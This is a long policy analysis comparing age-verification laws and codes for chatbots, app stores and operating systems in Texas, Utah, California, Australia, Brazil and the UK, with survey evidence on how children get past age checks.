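Both sides have to deal with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld another Texas age-check law. That law covers websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from minors, and it considered the burden on adults of proving their age incidental.

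The Fifth Circuit judges borrowed the wording of that test for the app-store law, but they applied intermediate scrutiny because they treated downloads as commercial. If a later court rejects that reasoning, the pornography ruling can't easily justify intermediate scrutiny instead. The app-store law also requires parental consent for news, music and books, which minors have a right to read and hear. Pitman considered the pornography ruling and excluded from his analysis the sexual material that Texas already regulates.

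Among chatbots, the ruling would be most useful in defending age checks for sexual role-play. Even there, the one-third measure would be difficult to apply, because a chatbot writes its replies on request and has no fixed set of pages to count. The Texas law also requires app stores to check a teenager's age before she downloads any other chatbot, so a court that accepted the law for a role-play app might still reject it for a homework tutor.

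### Utah, Louisiana and Congress

Utah passed the first app-store law of this kind in March 2025, two months before Texas. The two laws have nearly identical age categories, parent accounts, consent rules and information for developers, according to Jones. As first passed, Utah's law delayed lawsuits by parents until December 2026, well after companies' duties were due to begin. California instead chose to have the operating system pass on an age that users enter themselves.

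Google listed effective dates of 7 May 2026 for Utah's law and 1 July for Louisiana's. Both legislatures then amended their laws, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Neither law was in effect when Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported on the July order in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*. Alabama's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Google planned to serve Texas, Utah and Louisiana through the same interface, so a developer that has prepared for Texas has done much of the work for the other two.

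Representative John James and Senator Mike Lee introduced a federal App Store Accountability Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require age verification and parental consent nationwide, with the same basic age categories. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. It would override California's approach and the other state laws, including parents' right to sue under those laws. The bill had not become law when the Fifth Circuit heard the Texas appeal in August 2026. If Congress passes it, app stores would have one set of rules, but opponents could bring the same challenge, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

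## California: an age signal from the operating system, and a duty on the chatbot

California divides responsibility for age checks between operating system providers and chatbot operators. From 1 January 2027, the operating system provider must ask for the user's age and pass an age range to apps. The operator of a companion chatbot must determine whether each user is a minor, usually from that range, or protect every user as a minor.

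In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which places a duty on operating systems. On 10 September 2026, he signed AB 1856, which amends that Act, and Adam's Law (SB 1119), which places a duty on chatbots. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026) covers the whole package of bills in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

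### Four age ranges from the device

The amended act, printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), requires a screen at account setup where an adult enters the birth date or age of the device's main user. When an app requests the user's age range, the operating system sends one of the four that Texas also uses: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

Developers must request the signal when somebody downloads and launches their app. The law then treats them as knowing the user's age range, even if they ignore the signal. The same applies on the developer's website when the user signs in to the same service there.

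The signal is the main evidence of age, but a developer with "clear and convincing information" that the user is older or younger than the signal indicates must use that information instead. The act gives the example of an age that a parent provides for a child's profile within the parent's account. Streaming services had raised the problem of family accounts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856* (2026).

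Nobody has to check the age entered at setup. As Jones pointed out before Newsom signed the original act, users can type in any age. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes parents configuring devices for their children. The act accordingly defines an account holder as an adult or a minor's parent or guardian, but a setup screen can't detect whether a 14-year-old is holding the phone.

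Unlike Texas, California doesn't require a parent's consent for downloads. Legislators removed the bill's parental controls in September 2025, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1043* (2025). But the act covers computers as well as phones and tablets, including devices people already own. Providers have until 1 July 2027 to offer an age screen on devices set up before 2027. The act requires only that this screen "allows" the account holder to enter an age, so someone who dismisses it may leave the device with no age to send.

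AB 1856 prohibits anyone from requesting the signal unless a law requires it. This protects privacy less than it seems to, because the act requires every app developer to request the signal, even for a flashlight app.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable for a wrong signal.

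### What chatbot operators must do

Adam's Law uses the definition of a companion chatbot from California's 2025 law, SB 243. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that this definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations and meet a user's social needs, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

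Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators can either determine each user's age, starting with the signal from the operating system, or give all users the protections for minors, including limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. If an operator chooses the second option, those limits apply to an adult until the operator has actual knowledge that she is an adult, so operators with many adult customers will probably prefer to determine ages.

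An operator that excludes minors has far fewer duties than one that admits them.

| Duty | Operators that exclude minors | Operators that admit minors | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine each user's age | Yes | Yes, or protect everyone as a minor | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish an account of the age check | Yes | Yes, in a child safety policy | 1 July 2027 |
| Assess risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | No | Yes | 1 July 2027 |
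| Follow the rules on settings, crises, advertising and the chatbot's behaviour | No | Yes | 1 July 2027 |
| Pass an independent audit every two years | No | Yes, but companies with under $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032 | By 1 January 2029 |

For minors, memory of past conversations and push notifications must be off by default, and the time limits must be on. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in minors, claiming to be human or conscious, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks.

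Some of these rules are more flexible than New York's. California prohibits flattery only when it is excessive for the context, so a tutoring chatbot could tell a 12-year-old she is brilliant when she has earned it. Its memory rule exempts information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot could remember a nut allergy from one day to the next, or notice that a user has talked about self-harm all week.

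Adam's Law also sets different rules for children under 16 and for 16- and 17-year-olds. Parents must be able to switch off a younger child's access entirely. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may leave memory on by default if it has effective safeguards. Face scans are too imprecise to tell reliably whether a user is under 16, but a signal from the operating system can do so exactly if the person who set up the device entered the right age.

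Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A minor who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for her, can also sue over breaches of most of the safety rules.

Business groups opposed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The audit exemption partly addresses this, but a small company that admits minors still has to build parental controls, write risk assessments and maintain a crisis protocol. Excluding minors avoids most of that work, so the law gives companies an incentive to exclude them whether or not their products are dangerous.

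### Six months between two laws

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It was one of the first companion chatbot laws and the first with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. When an operator knew a user was a minor, it had to tell them they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

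Adam's Law deletes those three duties and replaces them with its longer list. The deletion has no separate start date, so it should take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, operators will have to determine which users are minors, but California's companion chatbot laws will require hardly any special treatment for them. During that time, the attorney general would have little basis under either law to fine a companion app for dropping its break reminders.

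SB 243's general duties remain in force throughout. An operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled.

### When there is no signal

The Digital Age Assurance Act covers apps but doesn't require browsers to pass the signal to websites. If an operator can't determine a user's age from the signal, Adam's Law applies a standard from California's 2024 law on social media addiction, which requires the operator to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong expect the attorney general's rules for social media to set the standard for chatbots as well.

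The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published on 15 May, would let operators choose any methods whose accuracy they can test and measure. According to Eichen and Leong, the proposal permits face scans, government documents and cryptographic proofs of age. As in Colorado's draft, an operator couldn't insist on a government document or treat an inconclusive check as proof that a user is an adult. It would have to let adults appeal, with a written explanation of the result.

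Operators would also have to publish figures on how well their method identifies minors. If the duty carries over to chatbots, OpenAI might have to publish an error rate for ChatGPT's age prediction. The proposal doesn't require operators to publish how many adults they mistakenly restrict, so an operator could report an excellent result by treating almost everyone as a minor.

A mismatch between the 2024 law and the proposed rules could force operators to check the same person's age twice. The law allows companies to use age data to comply with other laws, but the proposed rules limit that use to complying with the social media law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform California Children’s Social Media Protections Rulemaking Process* points out. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot might learn from a face scan on the network that a user is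 15 but be unable to use the result for the chatbot.

The rules are due by 1 January 2027 but will probably be late. In late November 2026, the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) still described officials as reviewing public comments. The state's Office of Administrative Law must then approve the rules, which can take 30 working days. If the rules are late, operators will have to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable determination.

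### The same false age in an app and on a website

The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that the proposed rules reject self-declaration because minors can easily claim to be adults. It cites studies showing that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms exclude them. But under the same rules, an "18 or over" signal counts as actual knowledge that a user is an adult, even though that signal may rest only on a birth date someone typed into a phone.

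The department had little choice, because the Digital Age Assurance Act gives the signal that legal force and a regulation can't override a statute. The legislature's decision is harder to defend. A chatbot operator can't rely on a false birth date that a girl types into its website, but if she enters the same date while setting up her phone, the operator of the app generally must rely on it.

Asking for an age at setup has some advantages. A parent is more likely to be present when a 9-year-old gets a phone than when she opens a website, and a child who doesn't yet know which apps will ask for her age has less reason to lie about it. Neither advantage helps much with a 16-year-old who sets up her own phone and knows that an adult birth date will open every app. I know of no test that shows how often people enter true ages at setup, and nobody can measure this in California until its system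 has run for a while.

Operators must also weigh contrary evidence differently in apps and on websites. In an app, only "clear and convincing" information overrides the age signal. On a website, the proposed rules would make an age determination unreasonable if it was inconsistent with what the operator knew about the user, including inferences drawn for marketing. If a user mentions her eighth-grade locker a few times, that might be enough to make a website's determination unreasonable but not enough to override the signal in an app.

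A signal that the user is a minor also deserves more trust than a signal that the user is an adult. Few adults would enter a child's age on their own phone, so "13 to 15" is probably right, except on some hand-me-down phones. A minor is more likely to lie by choosing "18 or over". A stricter law could accept the lower ranges as they are and require more evidence of adulthood for riskier products, such as companions that offer romantic role-play.

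Under current law, a companion app can avoid nearly all of the duties in Adam's Law by announcing that it excludes minors and admitting everyone whose phone reports that they are an adult. Its operator would then not have to provide time limits or parental controls for a 14-year-old who had entered a false age, unless it had clear and convincing information about her age.

### One 14-year-old on three devices

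Suppose a 14-year-old uses the same chatbot on her phone, in her laptop's browser and on her father's tablet. The operator allows minors, and it is autumn 2027, so the main duties have taken effect.

| Where she opens the chatbot | What the operator has | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| App on her phone, true age entered at setup | "13 to 15" | The version for minors |
| App on her phone, false adult age entered at setup | "18 or over" | The adult version |
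| Laptop browser, signed in to her phone account | The range from her phone | The same version as on her phone |
| Laptop browser, new account | No signal | The version for minors, unless another check finds that she is an adult |
| Father's tablet, his account | "18 or over" | The adult version |
| Father's tablet, her own account | "18 or over" from the tablet, "13 to 15" from her phone | Probably the version for minors |

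If her mother entered the right birth date on the phone, the girl can use the chatbot for up to two hours a day, with its memory turned off. Her mother can link an account to change those settings or switch off access. If the girl set up the phone herself and gave her age as 19, she gets the adult version of the chatbot.

If she opens a new account on the laptop, the operator can't accept a typed birth date under the proposed rules. It has to scan her face, ask for a document, use some other tested method or treat her as a minor. But if she signs in with the account from her phone, the false adult age carries over. So a girl who lied once during setup has an easier time on the laptop than an honest 19-year-old who opens the website for the first time.

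The tablet belongs to her father, so its signal gives his age range. AB 1856 limited the signal to a device's main user after Newsom raised the problem of shared family accounts, and the act creates no liability when somebody else uses the device. The operator has little reason to question the signal if she uses her father's account, but if she signs in to her own, it has two conflicting age ranges for her. The act has no rule for which one to use. The proposed rules would require an operator that knows a user is a minor to apply that knowledge wherever she signs in, which favours using the range from her phone.

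If a phone dates from before 2027 and has no age entered, the operator would probably have to apply the stricter standard even in the app. Many teenagers will have such phones at first, unless Apple and Google make the new age screen hard to skip.

### Linux, browsers and AB 1856

The original Digital Age Assurance Act covered anyone who develops, licenses or controls an operating system. That alarmed developers of Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies publish in many versions. A volunteer project may have no user accounts, no staff and no information about who uses its software. Anyone can modify the code, so a user could remove the age screen.

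Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the act, introduced AB 1856 in February 2026 after Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised these concerns. The bill exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 69 to 0.

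The exemption probably matters little for chatbots. When a user runs Linux, a chatbot operator still has its duties under Adam's Law, and it must apply the stricter standard because it receives no age signal. The exemption may cause arguments about Android, which Google builds on open-source code, although the version on most phones includes Google software that users can't freely copy or modify.

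A provision in an earlier version of AB 1856 would have affected chatbots much more, by setting up a similar age signal for browsers and websites. EFF objected in May that it would make every browser and website request users' ages, while the Assembly's appropriations committee described it as covering only those that other laws already required to verify age. On either reading, it would have covered companion chatbots once Adam's Law took effect.

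A Senate committee removed the browser provisions, and in July EFF (2026) withdrew its opposition to the bill. EFF still considers the original act a threat to anonymity, privacy and security.

Removing those provisions kept the signal from spreading to the web. With a browser signal, an adult could have opened a chatbot's website without giving anyone a selfie or a document, though false ages would have got through as easily as in the app. Without one, she may have to take a face scan that she would never need in the phone app. Operators also have a reason to send her to the app, where the check costs them almost nothing and the law protects them if the signal is wrong.

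## Australia's codes: duties on services, app stores and devices together

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes place duties at all three levels. Chatbot operators must keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from under-18s, app stores must check ages before some downloads, and operating-system providers must offer accounts for children. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026, according to *Online Safety Codes and Standards* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. eSafety, headed by Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, can direct a company to comply, and a company that breaches the direction faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million).

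Trade associations wrote the codes and eSafety registered them (eSafety, *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet*, 2026). In June 2025, before registering the codes for chatbots, app stores and devices, eSafety asked the associations to strengthen the draft. Companion chatbots were one of its main concerns.

### Material, not relationships

eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which contains the rules common to all the codes, lists five kinds of material that matter for generative AI: pornography; explicit descriptions of sex; material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; graphic violence; and instructions for seriously injuring or killing someone. A chatbot could tell a 14-year-old that it loves her and missed her all day without producing any of these, although New York will prohibit that conversation from January.

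Australia's lower house has since amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of people, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment doesn't ban children from using chatbots. Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

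The separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s generally doesn't apply to stand-alone chatbots, because it covers services where a significant purpose is to let users interact with one another. A companion built into a social media app comes under the codes instead. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires the app's provider to assess the risk that children will use the companion to generate restricted material.

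### Chatbot operators can check ages or filter

The code for most chatbots, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), exempts a chatbot from the generative AI duties if its controls make the risk of restricted material immaterial. Operators of other chatbots must estimate how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material, and their duties depend on that estimate.

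| Risk that children will generate the material | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| High | Check ages and block minors, either from the whole service or from generating the material |
| Moderate | Check ages and block minors, or prevent the chatbot from producing the material and test regularly that this works |
| Low | No duty to check ages or filter |

A chatbot built mainly to produce one of these kinds of material is automatically classed as high risk for that material. Even then, the operator has to check ages only where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable.

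The operator can use photo identification, a face scan, a credit card, a digital identity wallet, age inference or a parent's statement, but it can't rely on self-declaration or on terms of service that exclude minors. The codes set no maximum error rate for the permitted methods, and they state that a check isn't inadequate merely because some users got around it.

As in New York, an operator can avoid learning anyone's age by restricting all users. Adult users of a general chatbot lose little from this, but a romantic role-play app loses much of what its customers pay for, so it has a stronger reason to check ages or withdraw from Australia.

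Sites that distribute AI models have much lighter duties. Their terms must tell customers to follow Australian content law, and they must act against customers who break those terms, but they don't have to check ages. As in New York, age checks therefore don't reach a teenager who downloads a model and runs it at home.

### App stores check ages for apps rated 18+

Under eSafety's *Schedule 7 App Distribution Services Online Safety Code* (2025), stores had until 9 September 2026 to start checking users' ages before letting them download apps rated 18+. A store can use other measures if a check isn't practicable or if it finds a low risk that children will download such apps. Unlike in Texas, the store doesn't have to ask a parent about a 15-year-old's other downloads, and adults who never download an 18+ app don't have to prove their age.

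A companion app's rating determines whether it triggers the check. Developers may supply the rating, but the store must have a procedure for considering whether it is appropriate, and must review apps before release where practicable. As in Texas, though, a rating can't cover what a chatbot will write later, and reviewers have little time. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites figures from Michael Veale, a technology law professor at University College London, that Apple's reviewers have about 13 minutes per app.

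The store's contracts must also require developers to check ages themselves for simulated gambling apps and for apps whose sole or main purpose is pornography or self-harm material. The code's definition of pornography mostly concerns images, so a companion that offers sexual role-play only in text could have to check ages under the operators' code without being one of the apps these contracts must cover.

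The store code doesn't cover a store's own apps. Google's chatbot is subject to the operators' code, but Google doesn't have to treat the chatbot as an outside app in its store.

### Devices offer child accounts but don't check ages

eSafety's *Schedule 8 Equipment Online Safety Code* (2025) gives operating-system providers the weakest duties. They must let users set up accounts for under-13s and for under-18s, with default settings that reduce the risk of seeing pornography. Only a linked adult account can change those defaults for a child under 13, while a 16-year-old may be able to change her own. Nobody has to check the age entered at setup.

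The provider must share an account's status with those of its own services that need it to protect children. It doesn't have to share the status with other companies' services, so an Australian companion app may get no age signal from the phone. California will require that signal starting in January.

Manufacturers must explain how to set up the child accounts, and shops must tell customers around the time of sale that the settings exist. These duties do not stop a companion chatbot from talking to a child whose parent skipped the setup. Most of the responsibility for chatbots remains with their operators.

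### How companion services responded

eSafety had questioned four companion services before the codes took effect. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* concluded that none had robust age assurance. They relied on self-declaration, app-store ratings or both. Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, although the codes now require operators with high or moderate risk to have access to enough qualified people.

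The same publication reports a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Of these, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, and 8% had used a companion, equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally. The table shows the use of each service and the service's response, as eSafety later described it.

| Service | 10- to 17-year-olds who had ever used it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | Introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s |
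| Chai | 1% | Ended free access to companion chats and required a subscription |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | 0.3% | Promised further age checks |

By these figures, about 125,000 children had used Character.AI, far more than the other three services combined. Character.AI also made the most substantial change, but its ban on open-ended chat for minors was worldwide, so the Australian codes can't fully explain it. Chub AI's withdrawal affected perhaps 10,000 children, and those who use a VPN to appear to be in another country may still get in.

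Chai's subscription is not an age check. A credit card can be evidence that someone is an adult, but a teenager may be able to pay with a debit card, a gift card or a parent's account. The price will keep out some children, as well as adults who can't afford it.

Companion products may be a smaller part of the issue than ordinary assistants. Among children who had used any kind of AI, 54% had used it for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes. That category is broad and includes advice about physical health, but 22% had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or problems. Most of these children presumably used ordinary assistants.

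Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) examined the 50 most popular text-based AI products a week before the deadline. Nine had introduced or announced age checks. Another 11 had filters for all users or planned to block Australians altogether, which would also comply. The other 30, including three-quarters of the companion chatbots, had taken no apparent steps. Elon Musk's Grok had neither age checks nor text filters.

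ChatGPT, Claude and the companion service Replika were among those that had started. HammerAI planned to block Australians at first. Candy AI, Kindroid, Nomi and Pi said they would comply but did not say how. Reuters relied on public statements, company replies and test prompts, and some companies may have acted in the last week or afterwards. No later count using the same method appears to exist.

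### Enforcement so far

eSafety does not appear to have fined a chatbot operator under the codes by early December 2026. They gave companies a good deal of time. If a company had reasonable grounds for missing the March date, such as a major engineering change, it was not in breach while it could satisfy eSafety that it was working to comply by 9 September. That protection has now ended.

The regulator also can't yet use the codes' main tool for collecting evidence, which is to ask an operator or store to report on its compliance. The first report can't fall due until 9 March 2027. Until then, much of what the public knows about age checks on Australian chatbots comes from the companies' own accounts. In November 2026 Inman Grant argued that company assurances can't establish whether safeguards work and that regulators need the power to examine systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's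 *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

### Does a second check catch what the first misses?

A second age check catches more minors only if it is separate from the first. Suppose an app store and a chatbot operator each miss 10% of minors and wrongly restrict 10% of adults. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of minors get past both checks, but 19% of adults fail at least one. If the operator accepts the store's answer instead of checking age itself, 10% of minors get through and 10% of adults are restricted, the same as with one check.

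Australia's codes let the operator count another company's age signal as an appropriate check, provided that company used an appropriate method. This closes a gap in California's system, because an age that a girl typed into her phone wouldn't be enough in Australia. But if the store's face scan wrongly classified her as an adult, the operator can repeat the mistake by relying on the store's signal. A second face scan wouldn't help much, since a 17-year-old whom one algorithm estimates to be 25 may well get a similar estimate from another.

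The codes also treat an app store's age checks as a substitute for an app's own. Suppose a pornographic companion app doesn't check ages, in breach of its contract with the store. A store that makes no age checks must eventually remove the app. A store that does check ages doesn't have to, and the app's website, which the store doesn't control, can go on admitting minors. eSafety could still pursue the operator, but a small foreign company may ignore it. eSafety told Reuters that it might also act against app stores and search engines as "gatekeeper services". That matters most in such cases, because Apple and Google can't easily ignore an Australian regulator.

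On many routes to a chatbot there is no second check at all.

| How a minor reaches the chatbot | Age check by the store | Age check by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| App rated 18+ | Yes, with exceptions | If its risk is high, or moderate and it doesn't filter |
| App with a lower rating | No | Same |
| Website | No | Same |
| Chatbot made by the store's owner | No | Same |
| Model on her own computer | No | Nobody operates it |

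The store's check is most useful for an 18+ app whose operator ignores the law. Some of the 30 products for which Reuters found no compliance steps may be apps of this kind. The stores only had to start checking ages in September, and nobody has published figures on how many downloads they have blocked.

Before the codes, companion services excused themselves by pointing to app-store ratings, which usually rested on developers' own answers. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and the internet at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that companies had been "passing the buck" to avoid legal liability and inconvenience to new users. The codes make this harder by giving the operator its own duty, which applies even when the app store has failed.

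### Brazil's version

Brazil's Digital Statute of Children and Adolescents, in force since March 2026, also covers operating systems, app stores and online services. It requires more of operating systems and app stores than Australia's codes do. Their providers must assess users' ages by proportionate, auditable means and pass an age signal to apps. Services with content unsuitable for minors can't rely on users declaring their own age.

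The Brazilian law also addresses the risk that each company will rely on another. A service must have its own means of keeping minors away from unsuitable content, whatever the store or the operating system has done. A companion app with sexual role-play could therefore start with the phone's age signal but would not be able to rely on it alone. The drawback is that adults may have to prove their age to the app after their phone has already confirmed it.

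## The United Kingdom: how minors get past age checks

Britain has required age checks for pornography and some other harmful material since July 2025. The government and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, have since studied how children get past them. Almost all of this evidence comes from pornography sites, social media, games and dating apps rather than chatbots, so it shows which routes minors take but can only suggest how many would use them to reach a chatbot.

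Ofcom reports that eight in 10 UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

### Which chatbots the law covers

Under the Online Safety Act, a service that publishes pornography must use age assurance that is "highly effective" at identifying children. The same requirement applies to a service where users share content, if children are likely to use it and it doesn't prohibit pornography or harmful material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including face scans, photo identification and credit cards. Self-declaration can't meet it. The act doesn't require services to set a minimum age, or to use these methods to enforce one.

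Chatbots fit this scheme awkwardly, partly because they have no stock of material to classify in advance, as Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out. The act covers search services, publishers of pornography and services where users share content, so a companion that only talks privately with one user may fall outside it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's policy paper *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says the act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, but not some others, because of how they work.

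In February 2026, ministers planned to close this loophole, according to Reuters' *UK considers fast ban on social media for teens* (2026). By July they had taken powers to make all chatbots act on illegal content. This leaves out content that can be legal but still harm a child, such as material that promotes eating disorders.

The government has also proposed rules specifically for chatbots:

- Under-18s could not use chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content.
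- Other chatbots could not offer children sexual role-play.
- All chatbots except those for business or customer service would have to make under-18s take breaks, whose length and frequency ministers haven't decided.
- Ministers might ban children from some services that give harmful mental health advice.

The first of these rules depends on a definition that the government had not published by July. Newswav carried a press report that the age limit of 18 would apply to "romantic companion" chatbots, which is broader than DSIT's wording. Under the broader wording, a companion that professes love but refuses sexual conversation might have to exclude a 15-year-old, whereas under DSIT's it might not. DSIT promised the further regulations within a year of its July paper.

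### What children say about getting past checks

The most detailed survey, which the government commissioned, covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports that 78% had encountered an age check. More than half had ticked a box or typed a birth date, while 45% had faced a stronger check, such as a face scan or an identity document. Overall, 39% had got past at least one check, and another 14% had tried and failed.

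Other surveys give different figures. Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, according to Euronews (2026). Ofcom asked teenagers only about stronger checks.

| Survey | Ages | Had got past a check | What counts as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | 11–17 | 39%, ever | Any, including tick boxes |
| Internet Matters | 9–16 | 32%, ever | Any, including typed birth dates |
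| Ofcom | 13–17 | 5%, in the past 12 months | Stronger checks, such as face scans, photo identification and credit cards |

Much of the gap probably comes from the last column. About a quarter of the children in BMG's survey had pretended to be someone older to pass a check. Of these, 45% had given a false birth date, 11% had used a relative's identification, 5% had used somebody else's, and 6% had used a disguise or an altered image. So at most about 5% of all the children surveyed had used any of the last three methods.

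In the Internet Matters survey, too, the most common method was giving a false birth date, which 13% of children had done. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that this isn't a failure of age checks. The association represents companies that sell checks, but the objection is fair, since typing a birth date doesn't verify age. False birth dates are still a problem for chatbots, though, because ChatGPT starts from a stated age and many companion services have relied on that alone.

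In the best-known story from the Internet Matters research, a mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache before a face scan, which then estimated his age as 15. That result could get him into a service with a minimum age of 13, but it would not get him past a check for 18, and certainly not one with a seven-year buffer.

Children may hide or exaggerate what they did when asked about it. BMG usually reached the children it surveyed through their parents, who answered first and then handed over the device. In that survey, 4% of children admitted changing their apparent location to pass a check after saying they had never used a VPN. BMG suggests that a reminder about confidentiality may have made them more candid.

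The surveys also don't show how often a check works. They count a child who falsely ticked an age box years ago the same as one who fools a face scan every week. Of those who had got past a check, 60% had encountered a stronger one at some point, but that may not be the one they got past.

### What tracking and traffic show

Ofcom also tracked the websites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 used on their phones, tablets and computers, for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% opened at least one pornography site, and half of that group opened only sites with age checks. About 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left.

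Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also taken part in an earlier phase, before the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub, which added a check in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8. But one 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the first phase visited 25 sites in the second. Five children are too few to show how common either response is.

Ofcom acknowledges in its report on the study that turning on a personal VPN on Apple's mobile devices switches off the tracking software. The tracking may therefore miss the children who try hardest to get past checks.

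Traffic figures cover far more people but give less detail about each of them. Ofcom used estimates from the data company Similarweb for 58 pornography sites and found that average daily visitors fell sharply at sites that added checks and stayed broadly level at sites that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000.

Some users seem to have moved to sites without checks, but the figures don't show how many were minors. Adults who don't want to show a stranger their passport also have a good reason to move. Other users may have stayed on the same site with a VPN, which could remove them from the British figures.

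VPN figures have the same limitation. Ofcom estimates that 2.2 million people a day in Britain now use VPN phone apps, up from 1.2 million before the duties began. An earlier Ofcom estimate, based on another supplier's data, showed use rising to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November 2025. The two series conflict on whether the increase lasted, and neither records users' ages.

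Surveys suggest that most children who use VPNs do so for reasons other than getting past age checks. In BMG's survey, 26% of children had used a VPN, most commonly to keep their activity private. About 7% of all children surveyed said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. In a separate Ofcom survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5% had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The government decided in July not to ban VPNs or set an age limit for them.

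Dating apps may be a better guide to companion apps than pornography sites, because they attract older teenagers who want a relationship. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps, the same share as in May, before the duties began. Average time on each app ranged from one to four hours that month, so some of these teenagers were probably getting into the apps. The sample for December was only 118 people.

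Ofcom examined four dating services at that time, all of which used face scans. Two had no liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and more than one admitted users without an age buffer. The services have since begun to improve their checks, so the figures reflect a weak version of the technology. The services later flagged less than 0.04% of the users who completed a check as under 18, which could mean that few minors got in or that the services rarely detect those who do.

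### Apple's age check in Britain

In March 2026, Apple began asking iPhone users in Britain to confirm that they were adults. The law didn't require this, according to Android Authority's *Not a fan of YouTube's age checks?* (2026).

Apple requires adults with a UK account to confirm their age before they can use certain services or features. It first checks evidence it already has, such as a credit card on the account. Android Authority reports that Apple may also consider how long the account has existed. If that isn't enough, users can add their own credit card or scan a passport, a driving licence or one of four proof-of-age cards. Apple doesn't accept debit cards or gift cards, which teenagers can also have. A child under 13 can't create an account without a parent.

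People who don't confirm their age can keep using the phone, but they can't download some adult-rated apps. Apple also turns on a web content filter and a feature that checks for nudity in messages and video calls, and they can't change those settings until they confirm. According to Apple's *If you’re asked to confirm that you’re an adult*, minors in some places may have to join a family group with a confirmed adult before downloading apps.

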